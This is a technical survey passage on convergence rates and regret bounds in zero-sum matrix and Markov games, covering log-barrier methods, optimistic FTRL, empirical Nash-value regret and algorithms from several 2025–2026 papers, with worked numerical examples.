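### Reaching the lower bound

In April 2026, an uncoupled method without a seed reached the rate $t^{-1/4}$, with high probability and in every round. In *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) replace the entropy with the log-barrier $-\sum_a \ln p(a)$, so that one unlucky draw can no longer change the policy drastically. Suppose a player with learning rate 0.01 takes an action that has probability 0.001 and suffers a loss of 1, so the unbiased loss estimate is 1,000. Exponential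 weights multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. The log-barrier update divides the probability by 1.01, before the adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fiegel and colleagues did not compute the constants in their bound and expect them to be large in theory.

Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, extended the rate to discounted Markov games in October, under the same assumption about $L$ as Cai and colleagues. The difficulty was that one value estimate had two jobs. It had to average noisy samples quickly, and it had to change slowly so that the policies could keep up. Zhang's algorithm keeps two estimates per state. A fast one averages the samples, and a slow one defines the payoffs that the policies learn from. The slow estimate moves towards the fast one only after play has visited every state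 since the last move, and only by a limited amount. The penalty shrinks more slowly while the two estimates disagree. With $A$ and $B$ actions, the gap after $t$ rounds is of order

$$\frac{(A+B)\,(L+1)^{1/4}}{(1-\gamma)^{9/4}\; t^{1/4}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For ten actions each, $L = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, values range up to 10, and the formula falls to a gap of 1 after about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ rounds. Both players see the same rewards up to sign and start from the same estimates, so their value estimates always agree without any communication. That would not hold in a general-sum game.

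Seeing the opponent's actions removes the obstacle, because player 1 can then estimate each entry of the loss table separately. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, reach the rate $t^{-1/2}$ in matrix games with high probability. Their players estimate the matrix in epochs of doubling length and play the equilibrium of the estimated game with a log-barrier penalty, so they change strategy only about $\log t$ times. The players could not instead discard pairs of actions that look bad, because measuring the gap of one pair requires trying deviations from it, which may lead to pairs with a much larger gap. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) also matches the lower bound of order $\sqrt{d/t}$, where $d$ is the number of actions, up to logarithmic factors.

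| Game | Players see | Gap of current policies | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, Cai and colleagues | Own rewards | $t^{-1/8}$ | 256 times as many |
| Matrix game, Fiegel and colleagues (2026) | Own rewards | $t^{-1/4}$ (optimal) | 16 times |
| Matrix game, Hait and colleagues | Also the opponent's actions | $t^{-1/2}$ (optimal) | 4 times |
| Markov game with bounded $L$, Cai and colleagues | Own rewards | $t^{-1/(9+\nu)}$ | More than 512 times |
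| Markov game with bounded $L$, Zhang | Own rewards | $t^{-1/4}$ (optimal) | 16 times |

### Forecasting the next loss

Players who see the expected loss of all their actions can do much better than any of these rates. The usual method is optimistic FTRL, which uses the last loss as a forecast of the next one and adds it to the sum of past losses before choosing a policy. In matching pennies, this means counting the latest payoff difference twice. With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from equilibrium shrinks 3.5-fold in 1,000 rounds, whereas it grew 3.5-fold without the forecast.

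"Optimistic" means something different here than in V-learning. V-learning's value estimates are optimistic because a bonus raises them above the true values, to account for uncertainty and encourage the player to visit states it has rarely seen. Optimistic FTRL is optimistic only in that its forecast predicts that the next round will resemble the last. The forecast contains no bonus and does not encourage exploration. Bonuses can even prevent last-iterate convergence. Hait and colleagues point out that bandit algorithms that choose the action with the highest upper confidence bound keep occasionally returning to bad actions, which is harmless for regret but can stop the current policy from converging.

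With a forecast, a player's regret depends on how much its losses change from round to round, and in self-play they change only as fast as the other players' policies. This leads to equilibrium gaps that shrink almost as $1/T$ after $T$ iterations, compared with $1/\sqrt T$ for ordinary methods. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, list the best rates for Markov games. In the two-player zero-sum case, the gap to a Nash equilibrium is of order $\ln A/T$. For the CE it is of order $A^{2.5}\ln T/T$. For the CCE, the best rate had been $(\ln T)^5/T$, and they reduced it to

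$$\frac{(\ln A)^2 \ln T}{T}.$$

At a million iterations, $\ln T$ is about 36,000 times smaller than $(\ln T)^5$. But since every CE is also a CCE, the older result for the CE already gave a CCE at the rate $\ln T/T$. The new result has the same rate but depends on the number of actions $A$ through $(\ln A)^2$ instead of $A^{2.5}$. For 100 actions, $(\ln A)^2$ is about 21 and $A^{2.5}$ is 100,000.

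The proof adds up the regrets of all players. Each player's regret bound has a positive term for changes in the other players' policies and a negative term for changes in its own. If the learning rate is small enough, the negative terms cancel the positive ones in the sum, leaving only a logarithmic term. The sum could be small even when one player's regret is large, because another's can be negative, so Yorulmaz and Basar use a form of regret that is never negative. Their algorithm also lowers a player's learning rate when its play has beaten every fixed action by a wide margin.

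The algorithm otherwise resembles V-learning and uses the same learning rate for values. Its guarantee also applies to the same nested mixture, so the fast rate is not proven for the players' current policies. The constants are so large that with two players, ten actions and ten steps, the theorem guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after about $5.6 \times 10^{11}$ iterations. In tests on nine random games with two players, two states, two actions and two steps, the gap fell at about the predicted rate.

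### Why the fast rates need exact losses

These results assume that each player can look up the expected reward and the next-state probabilities for each of its own actions in every state, given the other players' current policies. Three problems arise when the players have to estimate these quantities from play.

With bandit feedback, the last loss estimate no longer helps forecast the next. Suppose two actions both have an expected loss of 0.5 in every round and a player picks each half the time. The true losses never change, so the last round's losses perfectly forecast the next round's. But the bandit estimates are 1 for the action the player picked and 0 for the other, so they jump whenever the player switches actions. These jumps do not shrink as the policies settle, so the bound returns to the ordinary $1/\sqrt T$.

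No method that learns from samples can converge faster than $1/\sqrt T$, because even a single player in a single state needs on the order of $A/\varepsilon^2$ samples to find an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Seeing every action does not improve this rate if the observations are noisy. Q-FTRL samples every action from a simulator and still needs a number of samples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. The simplest way to use the fast algorithm with samples would be to estimate every expected loss to within $\varepsilon$ in each iteration. That would take about $1/\varepsilon$ iterations of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples each, or $1/\varepsilon^3$ in total, which is worse than V-learning.

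When transitions are unknown, a player must also reach the states it needs to learn about. An exact lookup updates every state in every iteration, but a player in an ordinary episode learns about only the $H$ states it visits, so it needs bonuses or some guarantee that play will reach the others. Yorulmaz and colleagues assume such a guarantee for the bandit version of their 2026 algorithm, as Erez and colleagues did. Yorulmaz and Basar leave a sample-based version of their algorithm to future work.

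## A √K regret bound against an arbitrary opponent (2026)

Sampling noise means that any learner has regret of order at least $\sqrt K$, even when it plays alone. In the uninformed setting, V-OL guarantees only $K^{2/3}$, and for several years nobody knew whether this slower rate was unavoidable. It was also unknown whether V-learning could match the $\sqrt K$ regret of optimistic Q-learning against an opponent that never changes its policy. Two 2026 papers by the same four authors settled both questions.

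### A benchmark between the game's value and the best fixed policy

In February 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, replaced the benchmark of Nash-value regret with one that depends on what the opponent actually did. Let $\nu^1, \dots, \nu^K$ be the opponent's policies. The empirical Nash value is the value of the game when the opponent, at each state and step, may only use one of the $K$ strategies it used there during play:

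$$V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s) = \max_{\mu}\ \min_{k \le K}\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu,\ b \sim \nu_h^{k}(\cdot \mid s)}\left[ r_h(s,a,b) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V_{h+1}^{\mathrm{emp}}(s') \right],$$

with $V_{H+1}^{\mathrm{emp}} = 0$. Empirical Nash-value regret is the learner's shortfall from this value:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V_1^{\mathrm{emp}}(s_1) - V_1^{\mu^k,\nu^k}(s_1) \right).$$

If the minimum ranged over all strategies, the recursion would give the ordinary value $V_1^\star(s_1)$. Restricting the opponent can only help the learner, so $V_1^{\mathrm{emp}} \ge V_1^\star$, and empirical Nash-value regret is at least Nash-value regret. If the opponent always plays the same policy, the minimum is over that policy alone, so the recursion gives the value of the learner's best response and the regret equals external regret.

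In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent might play rock in the first half of the rounds and paper in the second half. The value of the game is 1/2, and always playing paper would have earned 3/4 per round. The new benchmark, the empirical Nash value, is between the two at 2/3. A learner that plays paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3 earns 2/3 on average against either rock or paper, and no strategy guarantees more against both.

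External regret is at least as large as empirical Nash-value regret, because the policy that attains the maximum in the recursion earns at least $V_1^{\mathrm{emp}}(s_1)$ in each of the $K$ episodes. The new benchmark is reachable because its recursion, unlike external regret, lets the opponent combine its strategy at one state in one episode with its strategy at another state in a different episode. In the combination lock, a coin toss decides in each episode which state is good, so after a few episodes the opponent has treated every state as bad at least once. The recursion lets it treat all states as bad at once, so the empirical Nash value is $1/2 - \varepsilon$, which is the value of the game.

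The benchmark does not depend on how often the opponent used each strategy. Suppose an opponent plays rock in 999,999 rounds and picks uniformly at random in one. Every action earns 1/2 on average against the random strategy, so the empirical Nash value is 1/2, although always playing paper would have earned almost 1 per round. A single round of equilibrium play by the opponent therefore lowers the benchmark to the value of the game.

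### Choosing how fast to forget

Liu and colleagues analyse epoch V-learning with an adjustable growth factor. Each epoch at a state is $1+\eta$ times as long as the one before, where $\eta$ can range from $S/K$ to $1/H$. (This $\eta$ is not the bandits' learning rate.) After $n$ visits, an epoch is about $\eta n$ visits long, so a small $\eta$ makes the learner forget old data quickly.

Their bound contains a measure $C$ of how much the opponent's play varies. Let $\nu_h^\star(s)$ be the mixture of the opponent's strategies at $s$ that holds the learner to $V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)$. $C$ adds up, over all steps and episodes, the total variation distance between the strategy the opponent used in the current state and this mixture. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two strategies assign to any set of actions, so $C$ lies between 0 and $HK$. With high probability,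 the empirical Nash-value regret is at most of order

$$\eta H^3 C + H^2\sqrt{\frac{SAK}{\eta}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For a fixed game, this is $\eta C + \sqrt{K/\eta}$.

If the opponent never changes its policy, $C = 0$, and $\eta = 1/H$ gives an external regret of order $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$. This was the first proof that a V-learning-type algorithm has $\sqrt K$ regret in a fixed environment, a question Tian and colleagues had left open. This bound equals that of optimistic Q-learning with its simpler bonus and is a factor of $H$ above the optimum.

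The improvement over V-OL comes from one step of the proof. The analysis of V-OL multiplied the excess weight of past visits by whole values, which can be as large as $H$. Let $N_\tau$ be the number of visits in epoch $\tau$ at some state, and $U_\tau$ the estimate computed from that epoch and used in the next one. Apart from bonuses, the state contributes

$$\sum_\tau N_\tau \left(U_{\tau-1} - U_\tau\right)$$

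to the regret, since $U_{\tau-1}$ is what the learner expected during the epoch and $U_\tau$ is roughly what it received. Subtracting the same number from every estimate doesn't change this sum, so one can subtract $V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s)$. Rearranging the sum then leaves $\eta$ multiplied by $\sum_\tau N_\tau (U_\tau - V_h^{\mathrm{emp}}(s))$, up to smaller terms. The excess weight now multiplies only the gap between the estimate and the benchmark. That gap stays open only if the opponent plays differently from $\nu^\star$, and its total is at most of order $H^2C$ plus terms for noise.

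If the learner knew $C$, the best choice of $\eta$ would give a regret of order $\sqrt K + (CK)^{1/3}$ for a fixed game. With a million episodes, the two terms are equal when $C$ is 1,000, and the $\sqrt K$ term is larger when $C$ is smaller. When $C$ is a million, the second term is 10,000, or $K^{2/3}$. In this worst case, the dependence on $H$ is slightly worse than V-OL's, by a factor of $H^{2/3}$.

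### Restarting without knowing the opponent

$C$ can be large even if the opponent changes its policy only once. In the rock-paper-scissors example, $\nu^\star$ plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. Its distance is 2/3 from always playing rock and 1/3 from always playing paper, so $C = K/2$. A second measure, $L$, is one plus the number of times the opponent changes its policy, so $L = 2$ here. An opponent that changes its policy slightly in every round has $L = K$ but may have a small $C$.

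Liu and colleagues handle both kinds of opponent with an algorithm that repeatedly restarts epoch V-learning. In each episode, the algorithm subtracts the reward collected from the optimistic estimate $V_1^k(s_1)$. The learner can compute an upper bound on a run's regret by summing these differences over the run and adding an allowance for noise. The run ends when the sum exceeds a threshold set to the size of the second term in the regret bound.

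The runs come in blocks $b = 1, 2, \dots$

1. Block $b$ begins with up to $4^b$ test runs, all with $\eta = 1/H$. If the opponent doesn't change its policy during a test run, $C$ is zero within that run, and with high probability the run never ends. Each run that does end is therefore evidence that the opponent has changed its policy.
2. After $4^b$ test runs have ended, the learner starts one long run with $\eta = 4^{-b}/H$. This run ends only if $C$ is too large for that value of $\eta$.
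3. If the long run ends, the next block begins.

The number of test runs that end is at most of order $L$. Their regrets add up to order $\sqrt{LK}$, because the total for several runs is largest when they have equal length. The long run in block $b$ can cost about $2^b\sqrt K$, which is as much as $4^b$ test runs of total length $K$, so it does not raise the order of the regret. The blocks stop when $4^b$ reaches about $(C^2/K)^{1/3}$, and $2^b\sqrt K$ is then about $(CK)^{1/3}$. For a fixed game, the result is

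$$\min\left\{\sqrt K + (CK)^{1/3},\ \sqrt{LK}\right\}$$

up to logarithmic factors. The learner has to know $K$, but not $C$ or $L$.

In the rock-paper-scissors example with a million rounds, ignoring all other factors, $(CK)^{1/3}$ is about 7,900 and $\sqrt{LK}$ is about 1,400. If the opponent alternated between rock and paper every round, $C$ would be the same but $L$ would be a million, and the bound would be about 8,900. An opponent whose strategies all lie within 0.001 of one another may also have an $L$ of a million, but its $C$ is at most 1,000, so the bound is at most about 2,000.

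These figures apply to an opponent that fixes its sequence of policies in advance. If the opponent reacts to the learner's past actions, the benchmark depends on policies the opponent has not yet chosen. The proof then has to hold for a grid of possible benchmark values, which multiplies the $\sqrt K$ and $\sqrt{LK}$ terms by $S^{1/4}$. Ordinary Nash-value regret avoids this factor because the value of the game does not depend on the opponent's choices.

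Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo had already proved a regret bound of order $\sqrt{LK}$ in 2021, even for a stricter measure that compares the learner with the best response to each episode's policy. The new part is the bound in terms of $C$, which keeps the regret at order $K^{2/3}$ when the opponent changes its policy constantly.

The February paper left the worst-case regret bound at order $K^{2/3}$. A lower bound of that order could not hold for every $K$, because a learner can treat each deterministic policy as one arm of a bandit. Its regret is then of order $H\sqrt{A^{SH}K}$, which is smaller than $K^{2/3}$ once $K$ is large enough. But with 100 states, 10 steps and 10 actions, that requires about $10^{3000}$ episodes.

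### A √K bound when the opponent moves second

Appel and Kosoy had obtained regret of order $\sqrt K$ in 2025, but with a weaker benchmark. They study robust Markov decision processes, in which each state and action has a set of possible distributions over rewards and next states, and an adversary picks one from the set on every visit. The learner sees neither the sets nor the adversary's choices.

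The learner treats each episode as a single decision, the choice of a policy. It estimates the adversary's options with a method modelled on a prediction market. Each hypothesis about the game acts as a bettor whose wealth grows if it predicts better than the market odds. An additional bettor profits whenever the odds overstate the learner's reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can then profit for long, so the odds must become accurate and not too optimistic.

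The learner then chooses a policy that keeps its regret small under every hypothesis the data cannot yet distinguish from the estimate. If the estimation error per episode is $\epsilon$, the regret per episode is at most of order $\epsilon\sqrt{HSA}$. The squared errors add up to order $HS^2$ over all episodes, so a typical $\epsilon$ is $\sqrt{HS^2/K}$. Multiplying by $K$ episodes gives

$$H\sqrt{S^3AK}$$

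up to logarithmic factors, if the rewards of an episode add up to at most 1.

Appel and Kosoy present this as an improvement on V-OL's bound. Liu and colleagues object that the adversary in a robust process chooses after seeing the learner's action, so the benchmark is the value of a turn-based game. In matching pennies that value is 0, because a player who moves second can always avoid a match. A learner that always plays heads against an opponent that always plays tails therefore has no regret by this standard. When both players move at once, the game is worth 1/2, and the same learner has a Nash-value regret of 1/2 per round, which a $\sqrt K$ bound against the turn-based value does not rule out.

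### Why epochs of a fixed growth rate lose

In November 2026, Liu, Luo and colleagues closed the gap for simultaneous-move games in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*. They first showed that epoch V-learning cannot achieve √K regret with a fixed $\eta$. For every fixed $\eta$ up to 1/2 and every $K$, there is a two-step game with a constant number of states and actions on which its expected Nash-value regret is at least order $K^{2/3}$.

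The paper uses losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. Consider a game with two steps and a million episodes. The learner reaches the same second-step state $x$ in every episode and has only one action there. The opponent makes $x$ give a reward of 1 in the first 990,000 episodes and 0 in the last 10,000. If the value estimate for $x$ is the plain average of all past rewards, it falls only from 1 to 0.99 during the last 10,000 episodes. Over those episodes, the estimates passed back to step 1 add up to a loss of at most 100, while the learner's actual loss is 10,000. If another action at step 1 led to a state that always gave a reward of 0.9, the bandit there would still favour $x$.

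A learner that forgets faster responds to a change sooner but has less data for each estimate and each bandit. Suppose an epoch lasts $W$ visits. A sudden change can add about $W$ regret, because the estimate does not change until the epoch ends. Restarting the bandit adds about $\sqrt W$ regret per epoch, or $K/\sqrt W$ over all $K/W$ epochs. For a million episodes, these two amounts are 1,000 and about 32,000 when $W = 1{,}000$, and 100,000 and about 3,200 when $W = 100{,}000$. They are equal when $W = K^{2/3} = 10{,}000$, at 10,000 each.

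The proof turns the two costs into two games.

- If $\eta \le K^{-1/3}$, no epoch is longer than $4K^{2/3}$ visits. The opponent never changes its strategy, and one of the learner's three actions is worse than the others by $1/(48K^{1/3})$. An epoch is too short to reveal such a small difference, so on average over the three possible positions of the bad action, the learner picks it at least a quarter of the time. Its regret is at least $K^{2/3}/192$.
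- If $\eta > K^{-1/3}$, one action at step 1 leads to a risky state and the other two lead to a safe state that always pays 1. The risky state also pays 1 until the opponent switches, and 0 afterwards. The learner keeps returning to it until the epoch there ends. For the worst switching time, the regret is at least $\eta K/90$, which is more than $K^{2/3}/90$.

The opponent changes its policy at most once in these games, so $L$ is at most 2 and the restart algorithm from February has regret of order $\sqrt K$ in both. The lower bound covers only epoch V-learning with a fixed $\eta$. Liu and colleagues argue that any method with independent estimates at each state has this difficulty, but they do not prove a lower bound for the restart algorithm or for V-OL.

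### Many candidate tables in place of one estimate

The November algorithm starts with a list of every plausible table of values and learns which ones to rely on, instead of correcting a single value estimate over time. For each state $s$ and each step $h$ from 2 to $H$, a candidate table $v$ predicts the total reward $v_h(s)$ from that point onward, in multiples of $1/K$. At step 1 every candidate has the same value, $v_1 = H$, the maximum total reward in an episode.

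For each candidate $v$, the learner also keeps a policy $\pi_h(\cdot \mid s, v)$ at every state and trains it as if $v$ were correct. A global weight $w(v)$ measures how much the learner trusts $v$. Each episode has four steps.

1. The learner computes mixing weights $q_h(v \mid s)$ over the candidates for every state. They may differ from state to state, but at step 1 they equal the global weights.
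2. It mixes the candidates' policies. Its probability $\mu_h(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ is the average of the probabilities that these policies give to $a$, weighted by the mixing weights.
3. For every candidate, it compares what happened at each visited state with the candidate's prediction.
4. It updates the global weights and all the policies together.

For the comparison, let $s$, $a_h$, $r$ and $s'$ be the state, action, reward and next state at step $h$. As in V-learning, the loss is what the learner misses out on, here according to candidate $v$:

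$$\ell_h(v) = \frac{H+1-h-r-v_{h+1}(s')}{H}, \qquad p_h(v) = \frac{H+1-h-v_h(s)}{H}.$$

The first is the loss after the move, and the second is the loss that the candidate predicted before it. The feedback for candidate $v$ and action $a$ is

$$g_h(v,a) = \frac{q_h(v \mid s)}{w(v)} \left( \frac{\mathbf{1}[a = a_h]\ \ell_h(v)}{\mu_h(a \mid s) + \lambda\, q_h(v \mid s)/w(v)} - p_h(v) \right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. The extra term in the denominator is Neu's implicit exploration, with a different size for each candidate. The factor $q/w$ corrects for the difference between the weights the learner used at this state and the global weights.

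The update is online mirror descent on the products $w(v)\,\pi_h(a \mid s, v)$, with an entropy penalty. It has a simple form. At each visited state,

$$\pi_h(a \mid s, v) \leftarrow \frac{\pi_h(a \mid s, v)\, e^{-\lambda g_h(v,a)}}{M_h(v)}, \qquad M_h(v) = \sum_{a} \pi_h(a \mid s, v)\, e^{-\lambda g_h(v,a)},$$

and the new global weight is proportional to $w(v)\left(M_1(v) \cdots M_H(v)\right)^{1/H}$. Both updates are exponential weights. Updating them jointly allows the proof to compare the learner with a pair consisting of one candidate and one policy. Separate updates would require an additional argument, because a candidate's weight depends on policies that are themselves still learning.

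One episode gives feedback on every candidate, because the learner can insert the same reward and next state into each table. The regret therefore depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, as in EXP4 with many strategies.

The proof pairs the candidate table of empirical Nash values, rounded to the grid, with the policy that attains the maximum in the recursion. By the definition of the empirical Nash value, this policy earns at least the predicted amount on average at every state after step 1, whichever of the $K$ strategies the opponent uses. The pair's average feedback at those states is therefore at most zero. At step 1 the prediction is $H$, and the pair falls short of it by at most $H - V_1^{\mathrm{emp}}(s_1)$, apart from rounding. Mirror descent ensures that the learner's total feedback is not much worse than the pair's.

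### Keeping local estimates in line with the executed policy

The remaining question is whether the learner's feedback measures the reward it actually lost. Suppose the learner followed one candidate throughout an episode. Its shortfall at step $h$ is $v_h(s_h) - r_h - v_{h+1}(s_{h+1})$. When one adds up these shortfalls, each prediction after step 1 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

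$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( v_h(s_h) - r_h - v_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) \right) = H - \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h.$$

The total shortfall is exactly what the learner failed to earn, even if the candidate's predictions are wrong. In the million-episode example, a candidate that predicts 0.99 for state $x$ has a shortfall of 0.99 there in each of the last 10,000 episodes, and the other 0.01 appears at step 1. The feedback therefore includes the whole loss of 10,000, whereas with the running average it included at most 100.

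The fixed prediction at step 1 also stops candidates from gaining by predicting low values. Low predictions are easy to meet at later states, but they cause a large shortfall at step 1.

The cancellation is no longer exact when the learner mixes several candidates. The learner may credit the next state with one value at step $h$, then measure the outcome against a lower value at step $h+1$. The difference, which Liu and colleagues call drift, is loss that the feedback does not capture. The learner could remove it by following, at each state, only the candidate with the highest prediction there, because the value used at step $h+1$ would then be at least the value credited at step $h$. But that candidate may have a tiny global weight, and the factor $q/w$ would make its feedback very noisy.

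Suppose candidate 1 has a global weight of 0.01 and predicts a reward of 1 in state $y$, while candidate 2 has a weight of 0.99 and predicts 0. Only candidate 1's policy leads to $y$, so play reaches $y$ in 1% of episodes. If the learner used the global weights in $y$, step 1 would credit the move with 1, but the average prediction in $y$ would be 0.01, so the feedback would omit up to 0.99 of loss per visit. If the learner follows only candidate 1 in $y$, the feedback omits none of the loss. The noise factor there is 100, but because play rarely reaches $y$, the noise contributes an average of order $\lambda$ per episode.

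This balance holds in general. Using only a group of candidates with total weight $m$ at a state adds noise of order $A\lambda/m$, while averaging the possible drift over the global weights multiplies it by $m$. Each state therefore adds at most order $A\lambda$ to an episode's total drift and noise. The learner finds the mixing weights by working backwards from the last step and solving a convex optimisation problem at each state. It minimises the sum of drift and noise for the worst possible transition probabilities, because the opponent might use an action it has never used before.

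With $S$ states at each step, the game has $HS$ states in all, so drift and noise together cost at most order $HSA\lambda$ per episode. The logarithm of the number of candidates is about $HS\ln(HK)$, and starting from uniform weights costs order $H^2S/\lambda$ in total, up to logarithmic factors. These figures are for losses divided by $H$. Choosing the best $\lambda$ and multiplying by $H$ gives

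$$H \cdot \sqrt{H^2S \cdot HSAK} = H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK}.$$

Liu and colleagues write this as $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, because their $S$ is the total number of states across all steps. The bound holds with high probability for empirical Nash-value regret, and so also for Nash-value regret. The opponent may react to everything that happened in earlier episodes and may choose its policy after seeing the learner's policy for the current episode, but it cannot predict the learner's random draws. Like V-OL's bound, this one does not depend on the number of actions the opponent has.

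According to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-6 materially influenced parts of the lower-bound argument, the algorithm and its analysis.

### What the faster rate costs

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. Its last column gives the number of episodes needed for an average regret of 0.01 with 10 steps, 100 states per step and 10 actions for the learner.

| Algorithm | Learner competes with | Regret | Polynomial time | Episodes |
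|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-OL | Value of the game | $H^2(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ | Yes | $10^{15}$ |
| Restarts, opponent never changes | Best fixed policy | $\sqrt{H^5SAK}$ | Yes | $10^{12}$ |
| Restarts, worst case | Empirical Nash value | $H^{8/3}(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}$ | Yes | $10^{17}$ |
| Candidate tables | Empirical Nash value | $H^{5/2}S\sqrt{AK}$ | No | $10^{14}$ |
| Lower bound | Value of the game | $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ | | $10^{10}$ |

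The new bound has the best possible dependence on $K$ and $A$. It exceeds the lower bound by a factor of $H\sqrt S$, which is 100 in the example. It becomes smaller than V-OL's bound once $K$ exceeds $H^3S^4A$, which is $10^{12}$ episodes here. Against an opponent with a fixed sequence of policies, the restart algorithm has a smaller bound if $L$ is below $S$. With 100 states, the candidate tables therefore help only if the opponent changes its policy about 100 times or more.

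The algorithm takes too much computation to run even on tiny games. With $10^{12}$ episodes, the list in the example can contain up to about $10^{13{,}000}$ tables, and the learner stores a weight and a full set of policies for each. With only two steps, two states at the second step and 1,000 episodes, there are still about a million tables. The running time is of order $N^{7/2}$ in the number of tables $N$, and the paper's formula gives roughly $10^{25}$ operations for this small game. V-OL would store only a few numbers for the same game.

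The best known worst-case regret bound for polynomial-time algorithms is still $K^{2/3}$. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach $\sqrt K$. Their regret bound doesn't rule it out, and neither does the lower bound for epoch V-learning, which applies only to one way of forgetting.
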